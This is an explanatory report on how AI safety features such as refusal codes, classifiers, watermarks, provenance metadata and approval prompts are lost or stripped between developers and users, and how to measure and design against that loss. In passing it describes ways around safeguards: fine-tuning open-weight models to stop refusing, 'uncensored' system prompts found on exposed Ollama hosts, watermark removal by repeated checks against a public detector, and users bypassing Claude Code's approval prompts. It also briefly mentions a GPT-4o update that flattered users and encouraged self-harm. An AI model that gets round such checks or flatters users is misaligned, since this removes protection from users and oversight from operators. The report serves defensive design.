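# Designing AI safety features that keep working when others remove or ignore them

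## How safety features get lost between the developer and the user

An AI safety feature is any control or signal that someone adds to an AI system to prevent or reveal harm. Examples include a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon, a model's refusal to answer, a prompt that asks a person to approve an action before a program takes it, and a mark that identifies a picture as AI-generated. Developers, the companies that train AI models, build in many such features. But most people reach a model through someone else's product, and a feature that worked when it left the developer may be gone by the time the answer or picture reaches them. Stripping is the loss of a safety feature after it leaves its maker, whether someone removes it on purpose, software loses it while processing a file or message, or it arrives intact but the receiving software ignores it.

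Researchers describe the parties involved as an AI supply chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) divides it into six roles: infrastructure, model providers, data providers, intermediaries, consumer-facing firms and users. The deployer, or operator, is the party that puts an AI system to use, often inside its own product. An intermediary is a party or program, such as a hosting service, software library or online platform, that passes along requests, models or content.

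Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a customer-service chatbot. One organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, a client's programmers add safety filters and company knowledge, and users' preferences shape the answers. Each party generally sees and controls only the part it manages, so typically nobody observes the whole. Knowledge of risks also fails to reach other parties, which *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes partly to commercial confidentiality and partly to firms not knowing they have created a risk; some risks also appear only when separately built parts work together. A developer can therefore test a feature thoroughly on its own systems and learn little about what users get.

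When a reseller sends many customers' requests through one account, the developer sees only one customer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has offered a partial remedy since October. Platforms, gateways and resellers can now tell it which end customer each request is for (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Anthropic can then restrict a single abuser without cutting off the whole business.

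### One request

Suppose a software company runs a help chat on a model it rents from a developer, and a customer types something that sounds like a request for help breaking into a server.

Developers use two kinds of safeguard. The first is training the model itself to refuse. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. The model's refusal then appears as ordinary text. The second is a safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests, outputs or actions and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic runs classifiers on Claude's replies as the text arrives piece by piece. When a classifier blocks a reply, the text stops and the reply carries a short code in a separate field. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives the code as "refusal", with a category such as "cyber" and a one-line explanation.

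A code like this is a safety signal, meaning a message from one part of a system to another, or to a person, that something is unsafe, refused or AI-generated. It is easy to miss because the reply arrives with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success. Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will not detect it. Some refusals take other forms. A request that fails Anthropic's input checks returns an error, and a refusal by the model itself is just text, with no code to mark it.

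Many deployers reach the model through a hosting service such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic lists the refusal signal as available on all of them, and a host can add its own filters. The response then often passes through a software library such as LiteLLM, which lets one program use many developers' models in a single format. According to LiteLLM's *Output*, the library translates every provider's code for why a response ended into one of five values, including "stop" for a normal ending and "content_filter" for a blocked one. It keeps the original code in a side field whenever the two differ.

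The deployer's app adds its own layer. This includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer places ahead of the user's messages ("answer only questions about our product"), and may include a second filter or an approval prompt. It also includes the code that decides what appears on the screen. Pan (2026) complains in *The Finish Reason Your Code Never Inspects* that tutorials teach programmers to take the text out of the reply without reading the finish-reason field next to it. An app written that way treats a refusal, a truncated answer and a finished answer all as successes. Pan compares this with web programs of twenty years ago that read the body of a page without checking whether the server had reported an error.

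When a safety classifier stops a reply, the customer may see text that breaks off mid-sentence. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude 4* gives a sample refused reply whose entire text is "I would be happy to assist you. You can". In an earlier version of *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic told deployers that the reply would contain no refusal message and that they had to write one themselves. If the deployer never did, and the customer posts the fragment on a public forum to ask what went wrong, other readers can't tell from the post that a safety classifier ended the reply.

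### One picture

If the same company asks an image model for an advertising picture, the developer can mark the picture in two ways. The first way is metadata, which is information stored in a file beside its visible or audible content. Content Credentials are signed metadata that record a file's origin and later edits, using an open industry standard called C2PA. The second way is a watermark, a pattern in the content itself that software can detect and people normally cannot see. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's watermarking centres on images and audio, while Anthropic watermarks text. The European Union's code of practice on marking AI content generally calls for two separate marks on images, audio and video because, as Search Engine Journal reports, no single technique meets all of its requirements.

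Content can lose one of the two kinds of mark as early as the hosting service. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the text watermark is added at the model, so it is present whichever cloud host the deployer uses. Content Credentials are added when Claude creates a file, so they appear only where the host offers file-creation features.

Ordinary software can then remove the picture's metadata. The deployer's app crops the picture and saves it in a smaller format, using an image library that may not copy the metadata into the new file. A social platform recompresses it on upload and may not show an "AI-generated" label. Somebody takes a screenshot, which creates another new file. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways metadata is lost. A watermark in the pixels may survive all of this, but a viewer needs the right detector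 to find it, and developers do not always make their detectors available. Anthropic's detector, which is for text, is in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations.

### Removed, lost or ignored

Safety features are easiest to remove on purpose when the deployer holds the whole model. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Developers can publish input and output filters alongside such a model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call these filters trivial for anyone with the model to disable, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to switch off their built-in safeguards. Operators may also choose, for understandable reasons, to let some requests go through unchecked. Since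 April 2026, as LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* announces, they have been able to set the library so that a request continues when a safety check breaks down. LiteLLM recommends the setting for less critical checks, where keeping the service running matters more than enforcement.

Safety features can also be lost in processing, without anyone deciding to remove them. For example, a platform recompresses an uploaded picture to save space, and the new file lacks the original's metadata. Safety signals can disappear in the same way when one program translates them for another. A small program that a user named imspsycho uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, converts OpenAI's stop codes into Anthropic's. It turns "content_filter" into "end_turn", the code for a normal ending, so every later program receives a blocked answer labeled as complete. This one program is evidence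 that the mistake is easy to make, but not that it is common.

A feature can also arrive intact and have no effect because the receiving software has no instructions for handling it. In the help chat that displays half a sentence, for example, the reply contained the refusal code, but the app did not check for it. Sometimes programmers build this in ahead of time. In May 2024, a year before Anthropic introduced its refusal code, unsync (2024) proposed in *bugfix* that a gateway program convert any stop code it did not recognize to "stop", which marks a normal ending. Under that rule, the new refusal code would have been lost from the day it was introduced, without any further change to the gateway.

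The user cannot tell these cases apart, because the feature is missing in all of them, but each calls for a different response from the designer. A platform that loses metadata by accident may welcome a fix. An operator who turned a filter off will turn the next one off too unless their reasons for doing so change. Software that ignores a signal needs either an update or a signal that works without one. Some cases fall between accident and intent, such as a platform that has known for years that its compression deletes labels and has left it that way.

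### What makes a deployment legacy

A legacy deployment is a system still in use that predates a safety feature or no longer receives updates. Even a recently built app running the newest model can become one on the day a developer releases a new safety feature.

Old client code (the part of an app that calls the model) produces this combination. When Anthropic released Claude 4, it told deployers that their existing calls should still work without modification, but also that they should update their apps to handle the new refusal code. A deployer who changed only the model's name got a working app with a better model but no way to recognise a refusal. Software makers caught up at different speeds. Zed (2025), a code editor, added handling for the refusal code on 23 May 2025. The LiteLLM library released a translation for it more than ten months later, on 4 April 2026, and any app running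 an older version of the library still lacks it.

Other deployments are legacy because the deployer has pinned a model version, meaning that the app calls one exact, dated release so that its behaviour does not shift unexpectedly. Pinning is sensible engineering, but it shuts out any safeguard that the developer trains only into later models. A developer that still runs the pinned model on its own servers can retire it. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic gave users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months' notice of its retirement. The developer can also add a feature from its own side, as Anthropic did on 3 November when it began to watermark text from several models already in service, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the text may not carry the watermark if an app sends Sonnet 4.6 a non-default value for temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. A programmer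 who changed the temperature long ago to get livelier answers may now be removing a safety feature without knowing that it exists.

A developer has no such control over a model that others have downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can stop distributing such a model but has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. Those copies would also be hard to find. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports more than two million models on Hugging Face and compares their spread to that of software packages,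 but notes that records of which model derives from which are often poor.

Some products no longer get updates, such as a talking toy or a car's voice assistant whose maker has ended support or gone out of business. The device may keep working for years, but nobody will update it to recognize a new signal, so any feature meant to protect its users has to work with the code already installed.

### What to ask of a safety feature

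A designer can try to prevent others from stripping out a safety feature, keep the feature working despite stripping, or make its loss visible. Success at one of these goals is not evidence of success at the others. For example, a watermark might survive every kind of recompression and still be useless in an open-weight image model if the operator can delete the line of code that adds it.

To test whether a feature can withstand removal, the tester gives skilled people the access that a real deployer or downloader would have, and records whether they remove it and how much work that takes. A classifier on the developer's own servers should do well, because a deployer cannot edit it. For open-weight models, the result is rarely a plain yes or no. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removal onerous.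 The test is then useful for measuring how much effort removal takes, and the designer has to judge whether that would deter the people who might try it.

A designer who wants a safety feature to keep working assumes that files will be altered and signals mishandled. The designer tests the feature by running marked files through cropping, conversion and recompression, or by sending signals through old libraries and apps, and counts how often it still works. Anthropic expects its text watermark to survive copying and pasting and perhaps some editing, but says that heavy rewriting, translation or a very short passage can defeat it. Its streaming classifier is sturdier in one respect, because it stops the text on the server. Even an app with no code for the refusal signal never receives the rest of the harmful answer. The explanation gets lost, but the block still works, and the block is surely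 more important.

A tester can check whether a loss is visible by deliberately removing the feature and seeing who notices, and how soon. The loss of Anthropic's refusal signal is hard to notice because a deployer who watches only for errors will see a healthy service. Pan recommends that deployers count refusals separately and set an alert for changes in the count. LiteLLM's side field for the original code also helps, if somebody reads it. The loss of a content mark is even harder to notice, because a picture that has lost its credentials looks the same as one that never had any. Anthropic cautions that a missing mark does not show that content was made without AI. While most legitimate files also lack marks, viewers have no reason to find a missing one suspicious.

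## Measuring where a feature is lost

To find out where a safety feature disappears, a tester can plant one and follow it. The same procedure works for a mark on a picture and for a refusal code:

1. List the routes. A picture might go from the model to a deployer's app, then to a phone, then to a social platform. A different phone or platform makes a different route.
2. Make the items and confirm, before sending anything, that each one carries the feature.
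3. Send every item down every route with the default settings, as an ordinary user would.
4. Save a copy of what comes out of each step and examine it with the same tools as before.
5. Record whether the feature is intact, damaged or gone, and separately whether the software at that step acted on it.

Step 5 needs two entries because a platform can read a mark, show its viewers a label, and then delete the mark from the file. "Damaged" also needs its own entry because tampering with Content Credentials breaks their signature, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues explain in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). The file still has its metadata, but a checking tool will report that the signature is invalid.

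To find where the help chat loses the refusal code, the tester sends a request known to trigger the classifier, or replays a saved refusal, and logs the code as it leaves the hosting service, the software library and the app's server. If "content_filter" changes to "end_turn" between two logs, the program between them has mistranslated it. If the right code reaches the app but the customer still sees half a sentence, the app is ignoring the code.

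### A worked example

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, carried out most of this procedure on 21 September 2026. They asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool could make both, so they got 17 files. They found machine-readable marks in 15 of them using four free checking tools. The other two, both from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark. They then posted the images and videos from an empty account on Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the videos on YouTube. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

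They then downloaded the posts from the platforms that allowed it and ran the same four checks. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's detectors look for. So a platform could label a picture correctly and still provide copies that the next platform would struggle to recognise as AI-generated. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file.

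The Luma files show why a tester should also upload unmarked files. YouTube labelled Luma's video and Instagram labelled its image, although the researchers had found no machine-readable mark in either. The platforms must have used some other clue, and YouTube mentions an internal detection system. A label on a marked file is therefore fairly weak evidence that the mark survived the upload. The evidence is much stronger if an unmarked copy of the same file gets no label. An ordinary camera photo is also worth uploading, in case the platform labels files indiscriminately.

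Detectors also make mistakes. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies that make AI generators (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator, August 2026). Seven companies appeared to have none. Of the six detectors they found, only one recognised every test image from its own company's tool. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that Google's detector missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image, and that OpenAI's cannot yet check video. When a detector finds nothing in a downloaded file, the tester can't be sure whether the platform removed the mark or the detector missed it, so a second detector helps, where one exists.

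If a watermark detector is public, someone who wants to remove a watermark can keep altering a file and checking it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues recommend that companies add safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before making their detectors public.

### What the platform audits found

Indicator, which investigates digital deception, published its first audit of AI labels in October 2025. Over three weeks it made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool.

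The same month, Washington Post reporters ran a similar test with one clip, described in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). They made the clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. Only YouTube gave viewers any warning, a note reading "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that they had to click to open. The reporters also examined the file afterwards, which allowed them to tell whether the credentials had been removed or just not shown. All eight platforms had removed them, so anyone who later got the clip from those platforms couldn't use the credentials to check its origin. One clip can't show how often platforms remove credentials.

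Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table compares those results with the results from the September uploads.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
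| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |

Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is large enough that something probably changed there, but the two tests are hard to compare. The September researchers used ten generators instead of three, and their count seems to include labels that Instagram shows only in a post's description. The samples were also small. YouTube's eight videos were not a random sample, and even if they had been, five labels out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

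Audits of this kind also go out of date quickly. In November, X was testing automated detection and tagging of AI posts (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). By 2 December, Instagram was giving creators more responsibility for labeling their own AI images and videos (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026).

Planted files measure labelling when nobody is trying to hide anything. To study ordinary use, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 found with keywords such as "war", "police" and "politician", they identified 43 deepfakes, realistic fakes that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label, compared with 61% of the planted files. Part of the gap may come from people who remove the marks before posting or choose a generator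 that adds none.

This method is limited because nobody knows for certain which posts are fake. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the best fakes. Five posts they had judged unclear or free of such signs turned out to have a platform's AI label.

### Generators, upload routes and platforms

In its March audit, Indicator found that whether a post got a label depended on how the content was created, which device uploaded it, and which platform received it. A different party has to fix the problems at each of these stages.

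Some generators never add the mark, so a tester who doesn't check for it first can wrongly blame a platform for removing it. The Washington Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. OpenAI seems to have fixed this since, because a video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made in its developer playground in September 2026 did have credentials. In March, Indicator found that the Meta AI tool did not seem to be adding Content Credentials, even though Meta is on the steering committee of the group behind them.

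Other marks disappear before the content reaches the platform. In testing, Indicator found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata that many platforms rely on, and so did cropping. A tester who always posts directly from the generator's app would miss both losses, which is a good reason to test several devices and the steps people actually take between generating a video and posting it.

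Platforms may also fail to look for the kind of metadata a generator writes. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, used the March results to infer which metadata each platform read. Meta AI used IPTC's own tag, a simple metadata field that records how a picture was made. OpenAI and Google put the same information inside Content Credentials. Instagram appeared to read the tag but not the credentials, while LinkedIn appeared to do the opposite. Pinterest appeared to read both, but its software could not handle the more complex form of credentials Google used.

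This probably explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but missed Google's. LinkedIn needs to read a second kind of metadata and Pinterest needs to get better at reading one it already handles, but the scores alone don't reveal this difference. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both forms, which would also help with platforms that never update their software.

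Finally, a platform may read the mark and not tell the viewer. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped drive the C2PA standard, told Indicator in October 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. From outside, such a platform looks the same as one that never read the mark. An auditor can record that no label appeared but needs the platform's logs to find out why.

### Deployments that no provider can see

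Testers can plant items only on routes they can reach, which excludes most open-weight models running on other people's machines. One alternative is to scan the internet for these machines and query their configuration.

*Silent Brothers* describes a scan of this kind by SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. They searched for Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 machines exposed this way in 130 countries. At least 201 used standardised "uncensored" system prompts that explicitly remove safety guardrails.

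That is about one host in 870, but the share of self-hosted models with their safeguards switched off could be higher. SentinelLABS calls 201 a lower bound because the scan could detect only prompts that hosts revealed in their responses. An app that sends its system prompt with each request may leave nothing on the host to find. An instruction written in unusual words won't match a standard template, and an operator who downloads a model already fine-tuned to stop refusing needs no such prompt. The scan also can't detect machines that keep Ollama's default setting, which may well be most of the machines running it.

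The figure may also overstate how many models lost their safeguards, because some models will go on refusing whatever their system prompt says. The scan counted visible attempts to switch safeguards off. To learn how many worked, a tester would have to send requests to the models.

Most of the 175,108 hosts appeared only briefly. The researchers saw 36% of them exactly once, while 13% produced nearly 76% of all observations. The persistent core of about 23,000 hosts is therefore probably a better measure of how many unsupervised models are in steady use. More than 48% of all hosts reported that they could call tools, meaning that the model can run code or operate other software. On those machines, a missing approval prompt could matter more than a missing content filter. Finding a host also does not necessarily identify its owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to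 19% of the hosts, depending on the method.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If a feature must pass through n steps, and each step independently keeps it with probability p, it survives all of them with probability pⁿ. If each of five steps keeps the feature 90% of the time, its chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Every team could report 90% retention while about two in five users don't get the feature. For the feature to survive all five steps 90% of the time, each step would have to keep it about 98% of the time.

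In practice, steps keep different shares of the marks, so the tester multiplies those shares to find how many marks survive overall. If four steps each keep 99% and a fifth keeps 50%, then 48% survive. Perfecting the first four would raise that only to 50%, while improving the fifth to 90% would raise it to 86%. The main reason to check after every step, instead of only at the end, is to find the step where an improvement would help most.

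Showing that a step is safe also takes more test items than one might expect. If a step loses 10% of marks, there is about a 4% chance that all 30 items in a test will keep theirs. A test in which all 30 marks survive therefore can't rule out a loss rate just under 10%, and a 10% loss at each of five steps would leave 59% of marks.

The simple formula fails when the same property of an item affects what happens to it at several steps. In the March results, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled pictures from two of the three generators, or 67% of pictures if the generators supplied equal numbers. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both platforms would label the same picture 44% of the time. The correct figure is 33%, because only OpenAI's pictures would get a label on both. If Pinterest had missed the same generator's pictures as LinkedIn, the figure would have been 67%. The metadata format,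 which was set when the generator made the picture, largely determined whether each platform labelled it.

Gradual damage also makes the formula inaccurate. A watermark may survive one round of compression but be too faint to detect after three. A tester who gives each step a fresh file will then measure a high survival rate every time and overestimate the rate for the whole route. The formula can also underestimate survival, because a step can put a mark back. For example, TikTok writes its own label into a file, so a picture that arrives without metadata may leave with some if TikTok recognises it by other means.

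Testers should instead measure how often the feature survives each step using the altered items that come out of the previous step, then multiply those rates. They should also measure the share of items that still carry the feature at the end of the full route. If that share differs much from the multiplied rates, a step may be restoring the feature, or the test may have left out a step that real items go through.

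## Finding out why operators remove a feature, and giving them less reason to

Once a tester has found the step where a feature disappears, the designer needs to know whether somebody removed it on purpose, and what they gained by doing so. An operator who thinks only about money will keep a safety feature if it saves more than it costs:

chance of harm × share of the harm prevented × loss the operator bears > cost to the operator

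Operators have reason to remove a safety feature if it causes delays, drives away users or blocks harmless requests. Depending on the feature, they may also be charged for refused requests or have customers who object to watermarks.

Suppose an app has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million harm, and a feature would prevent that harm 90% of the time. The feature is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $9,000 a year, to everyone affected combined. If the operator would bear only a tenth of the loss, the feature is worth $900 a year to the operator. If it costs the operator $2,000 a year, the operator comes out $1,100 ahead by removing it, and everyone else loses $8,100.

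Even a perfect version of this feature would be worth only $1,000 to the operator, so making it better at preventing harm would not give the operator enough reason to keep it. For that, either the operator's share of the loss has to rise above 22%, through contracts and law, or the feature's cost has to fall below $900.

Designers usually have more control over the cost. Suppose the app handles 100,000 requests a year and the feature wrongly blocks 0.4% of them. If each of those 400 false alarms costs $5 in support time and annoyed customers, they make up the whole $2,000. Lowering the rate to 0.15% cuts the cost to $750. Even if the feature then prevents only 80% of the harm, it is worth $8,000 to everyone and $800 to the operator, who now has a reason to keep it because it is worth more than it costs. This does more good than a feature that would have prevented 90% of the harm but gets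 removed.

Operators rarely know these numbers. If the yearly chance of harm were 1%, about 90% of operators who went without the feature for ten years would never see it, while those who kept the feature would see false alarms every week. Many operators could therefore sincerely conclude that the feature does nothing.

The share of harm that a feature prevents also depends on the other safeguards in place. If a human supervisor would catch 95% of problems, a second safeguard can catch at most another 5%. But an operator who assumes the supervisor catches 95%, without checking, may remove a feature that was catching most of the problems.

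### Uber's disabled brakes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. The model came with City Safety, a Volvo feature that warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. With Volvo's help, Uber had set City Safety to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving.

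Uber first said it had disabled the braking to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later established the engineering reasons in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Volvo and Uber both considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread signals from the other. The car's brake controller also had no way to prioritize one system's braking commands over the other's if both sent them.

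Uber relied instead on its own software and a safety driver, a person behind the wheel who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The software was a weaker substitute for City Safety in some respects. It limited braking to 0.71 g, although the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking while it checked whether the hazard was real, and it did not alert the safety driver at that point. If its permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

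The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

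Uber had also weakened its human safeguard. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. Then a new tablet made logging simpler, and Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera in each car recorded the safety driver, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. The NTSB cites a long line of research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Better driving software would therefore have made the safety driver a less dependable replacement for City Safety.

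Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle in 20 ways. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20 simulations, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo assumed in its simulations that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety could respond to pedestrians, according to the NTSB. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash at the same speed on a closed course, using a standard XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. City Safety probably would have saved Herzberg's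 life or at least made the collision much less severe.

The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's warning and braking systems "without replacing their full capabilities removed a layer of safety redundancy" and made the tests more dangerous. It named the safety driver's failure to watch the road, rather than the switch-off, as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of safety drivers as contributing factors.

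Uber had a real technical reason for turning City Safety off, since two systems that compete for the same brakes could cause a crash. The NTSB accepts that the decision was a response to technical complexities. But when Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept City Safety on, having moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system would take priority in which circumstances. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, and it reported no increase in false alarms. That is limited evidence, because the cars were by then driving at no more than 25 mph around a one-mile loop.

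Uber probably disabled the brakes because it overestimated how much its other safeguards would catch. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that the division had no safety manager or formal safety plan. Nobody had the job of asking what would happen if the software and the safety driver failed at once. It is hard to argue that Uber disabled the brakes because someone else would bear the loss, since Arizona suspended its tests eight days after the crash and Uber closed its Tempe operation that May.

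AI developers get similar requests, for example when an operator wants a developer's filter turned off because it clashes with the operator's own. The developer then knows, before anything has gone wrong, why the feature is about to be removed. Volvo was in that position and could have insisted on fixing the radar conflict first, or asked Uber to show that its replacement could brake at least as well as City Safety.

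### Bypassed machine guards

Factories have had this problem for much longer. Many machines have an interlock, a switch that stops the moving parts when somebody opens a protective door. Workers can often bypass the switch with a spare part or a piece of tape. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* describes a survey of 839 people, mostly workplace safety professionals, that Germany's statutory accident insurers ran between 2020 and 2022. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% only for certain tasks and 10% permanently. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from defeated guards.

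These workers risk their own hands, so they can't be defeating guards just because somebody else bears the loss. The survey suggests that they do it because guards hinder their work. Respondents most often named fault-finding (63.3%), setup (52.1%) and repair (51.1%) as the tasks for which people defeat safeguards. In all three, a worker needs to see the machine move, and a closed door gets in the way. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as doors. Only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam and generally hinder the work less.

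Just over half of the respondents (50.7%) said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. In companies that tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, against 22.9% elsewhere. Respondents in those companies were about twice as likely to report that the practice had caused an accident (36.8% against 17.9%). Company size may explain part of this, because small firms were both more tolerant and more likely to have defeated safeguards.

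One weakness of the survey is that it collected estimates from people who chose to answer, many of whom would have seen it at trade fairs or on social media. According to IFA, the insurers' research institute, the only systematic investigation is still a study published in 2006, which found that workers had bypassed more than a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines. The survey's figure for wood and metal companies was 39.6% of machines. The 2006 figure counts safeguards and the survey's counts machines, but neither suggests that bypassing is rare.

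IFA developed a method for predicting which guards people will defeat, and the international standard for interlocks, ISO 14119, has adopted it. It works as follows:

1. List the machine's operating modes, its guards, and every task that people do in the guarded area, including setup, cleaning and clearing jams.
2. For each task, ask whether the operating mode permits it and whether a worker can do it without defeating the guard.
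3. Rate what the worker would gain by defeating the guard as nothing (0), minor (+) or substantial (++). The standard's table, which Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020) reproduces, covers gains such as speed, convenience, precision, a better view and fewer interruptions.
4. Treat any gain as an incentive, however small. If a worker can't do a task without defeating the guard, the machine is unsafe whatever the other ratings are, as IFA's *A new app* (2018) explains.
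5. Redesign the guard or add another operating mode to remove the incentive. If some incentive remains, make the guard harder to defeat.

Making a guard harder to defeat probably won't stop a worker who has a strong enough reason to get around it. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) warns designers that people will sooner or later disable safeguards that obstruct production. It recommends, for example, a special operating mode for setup in which a trained worker can move the machine safely in short steps with the door open. It also holds manufacturers partly responsible when they could have foreseen that people would defeat a guard, and asks them to have their service technicians look for defeated guards and report them to the design department. But in the survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard while installing or servicing a machine.

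*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes how four companies tried a longer version of the method, with 72 possible incentives. Ratings for the same guard varied by task. On one conveyor, the likelihood that workers would bypass the locked enclosure was rated high for clearing a jam and moderate for the weekly cleaning. The ratings are subjective, and the study recommends including the machine's operators, because safety staff who do not run the machine can misjudge what gets in the way.

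### The same method for an AI feature

A designer can do this exercise for an AI feature in an afternoon. The table below applies it to a coding agent, a program that uses an AI model to write and run code on someone's computer. The guard is an approval prompt that appears before each command. The ratings are illustrative, and real ones should come from people who use the agent every day.

| Task | Can the user do it with the prompt on? | Gain from removing the prompt | Possible redesign |
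|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same tests 50 times a day | Yes, slowly | ++ | Let those exact commands run without a prompt |
| Leave the agent working overnight | No, it stops and waits | ++ | Replace the prompt with an automatic check |
| Experiment on a sealed-off test machine | Yes | + | Drop the prompt there, since little can go wrong |
| Delete records from a live database | Yes | 0 | Keep the prompt |

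The overnight job matters most. The approval prompt makes this legitimate task impossible, so by IFA's rule it fails as a design. Users who want the job done will turn the prompt off, and it will still be off when the agent reaches the live database.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Anthropic had this problem with its own coding agent, Claude Code. By default, it asked users to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two alternatives for users who tired of this. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, but then had to configure every new capability. Or they could skip all the prompts with a single setting, which was effortless but left them with no protection.

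Anthropic counted users' answers to permission prompts and examined their settings. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules were far broader than they looked. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

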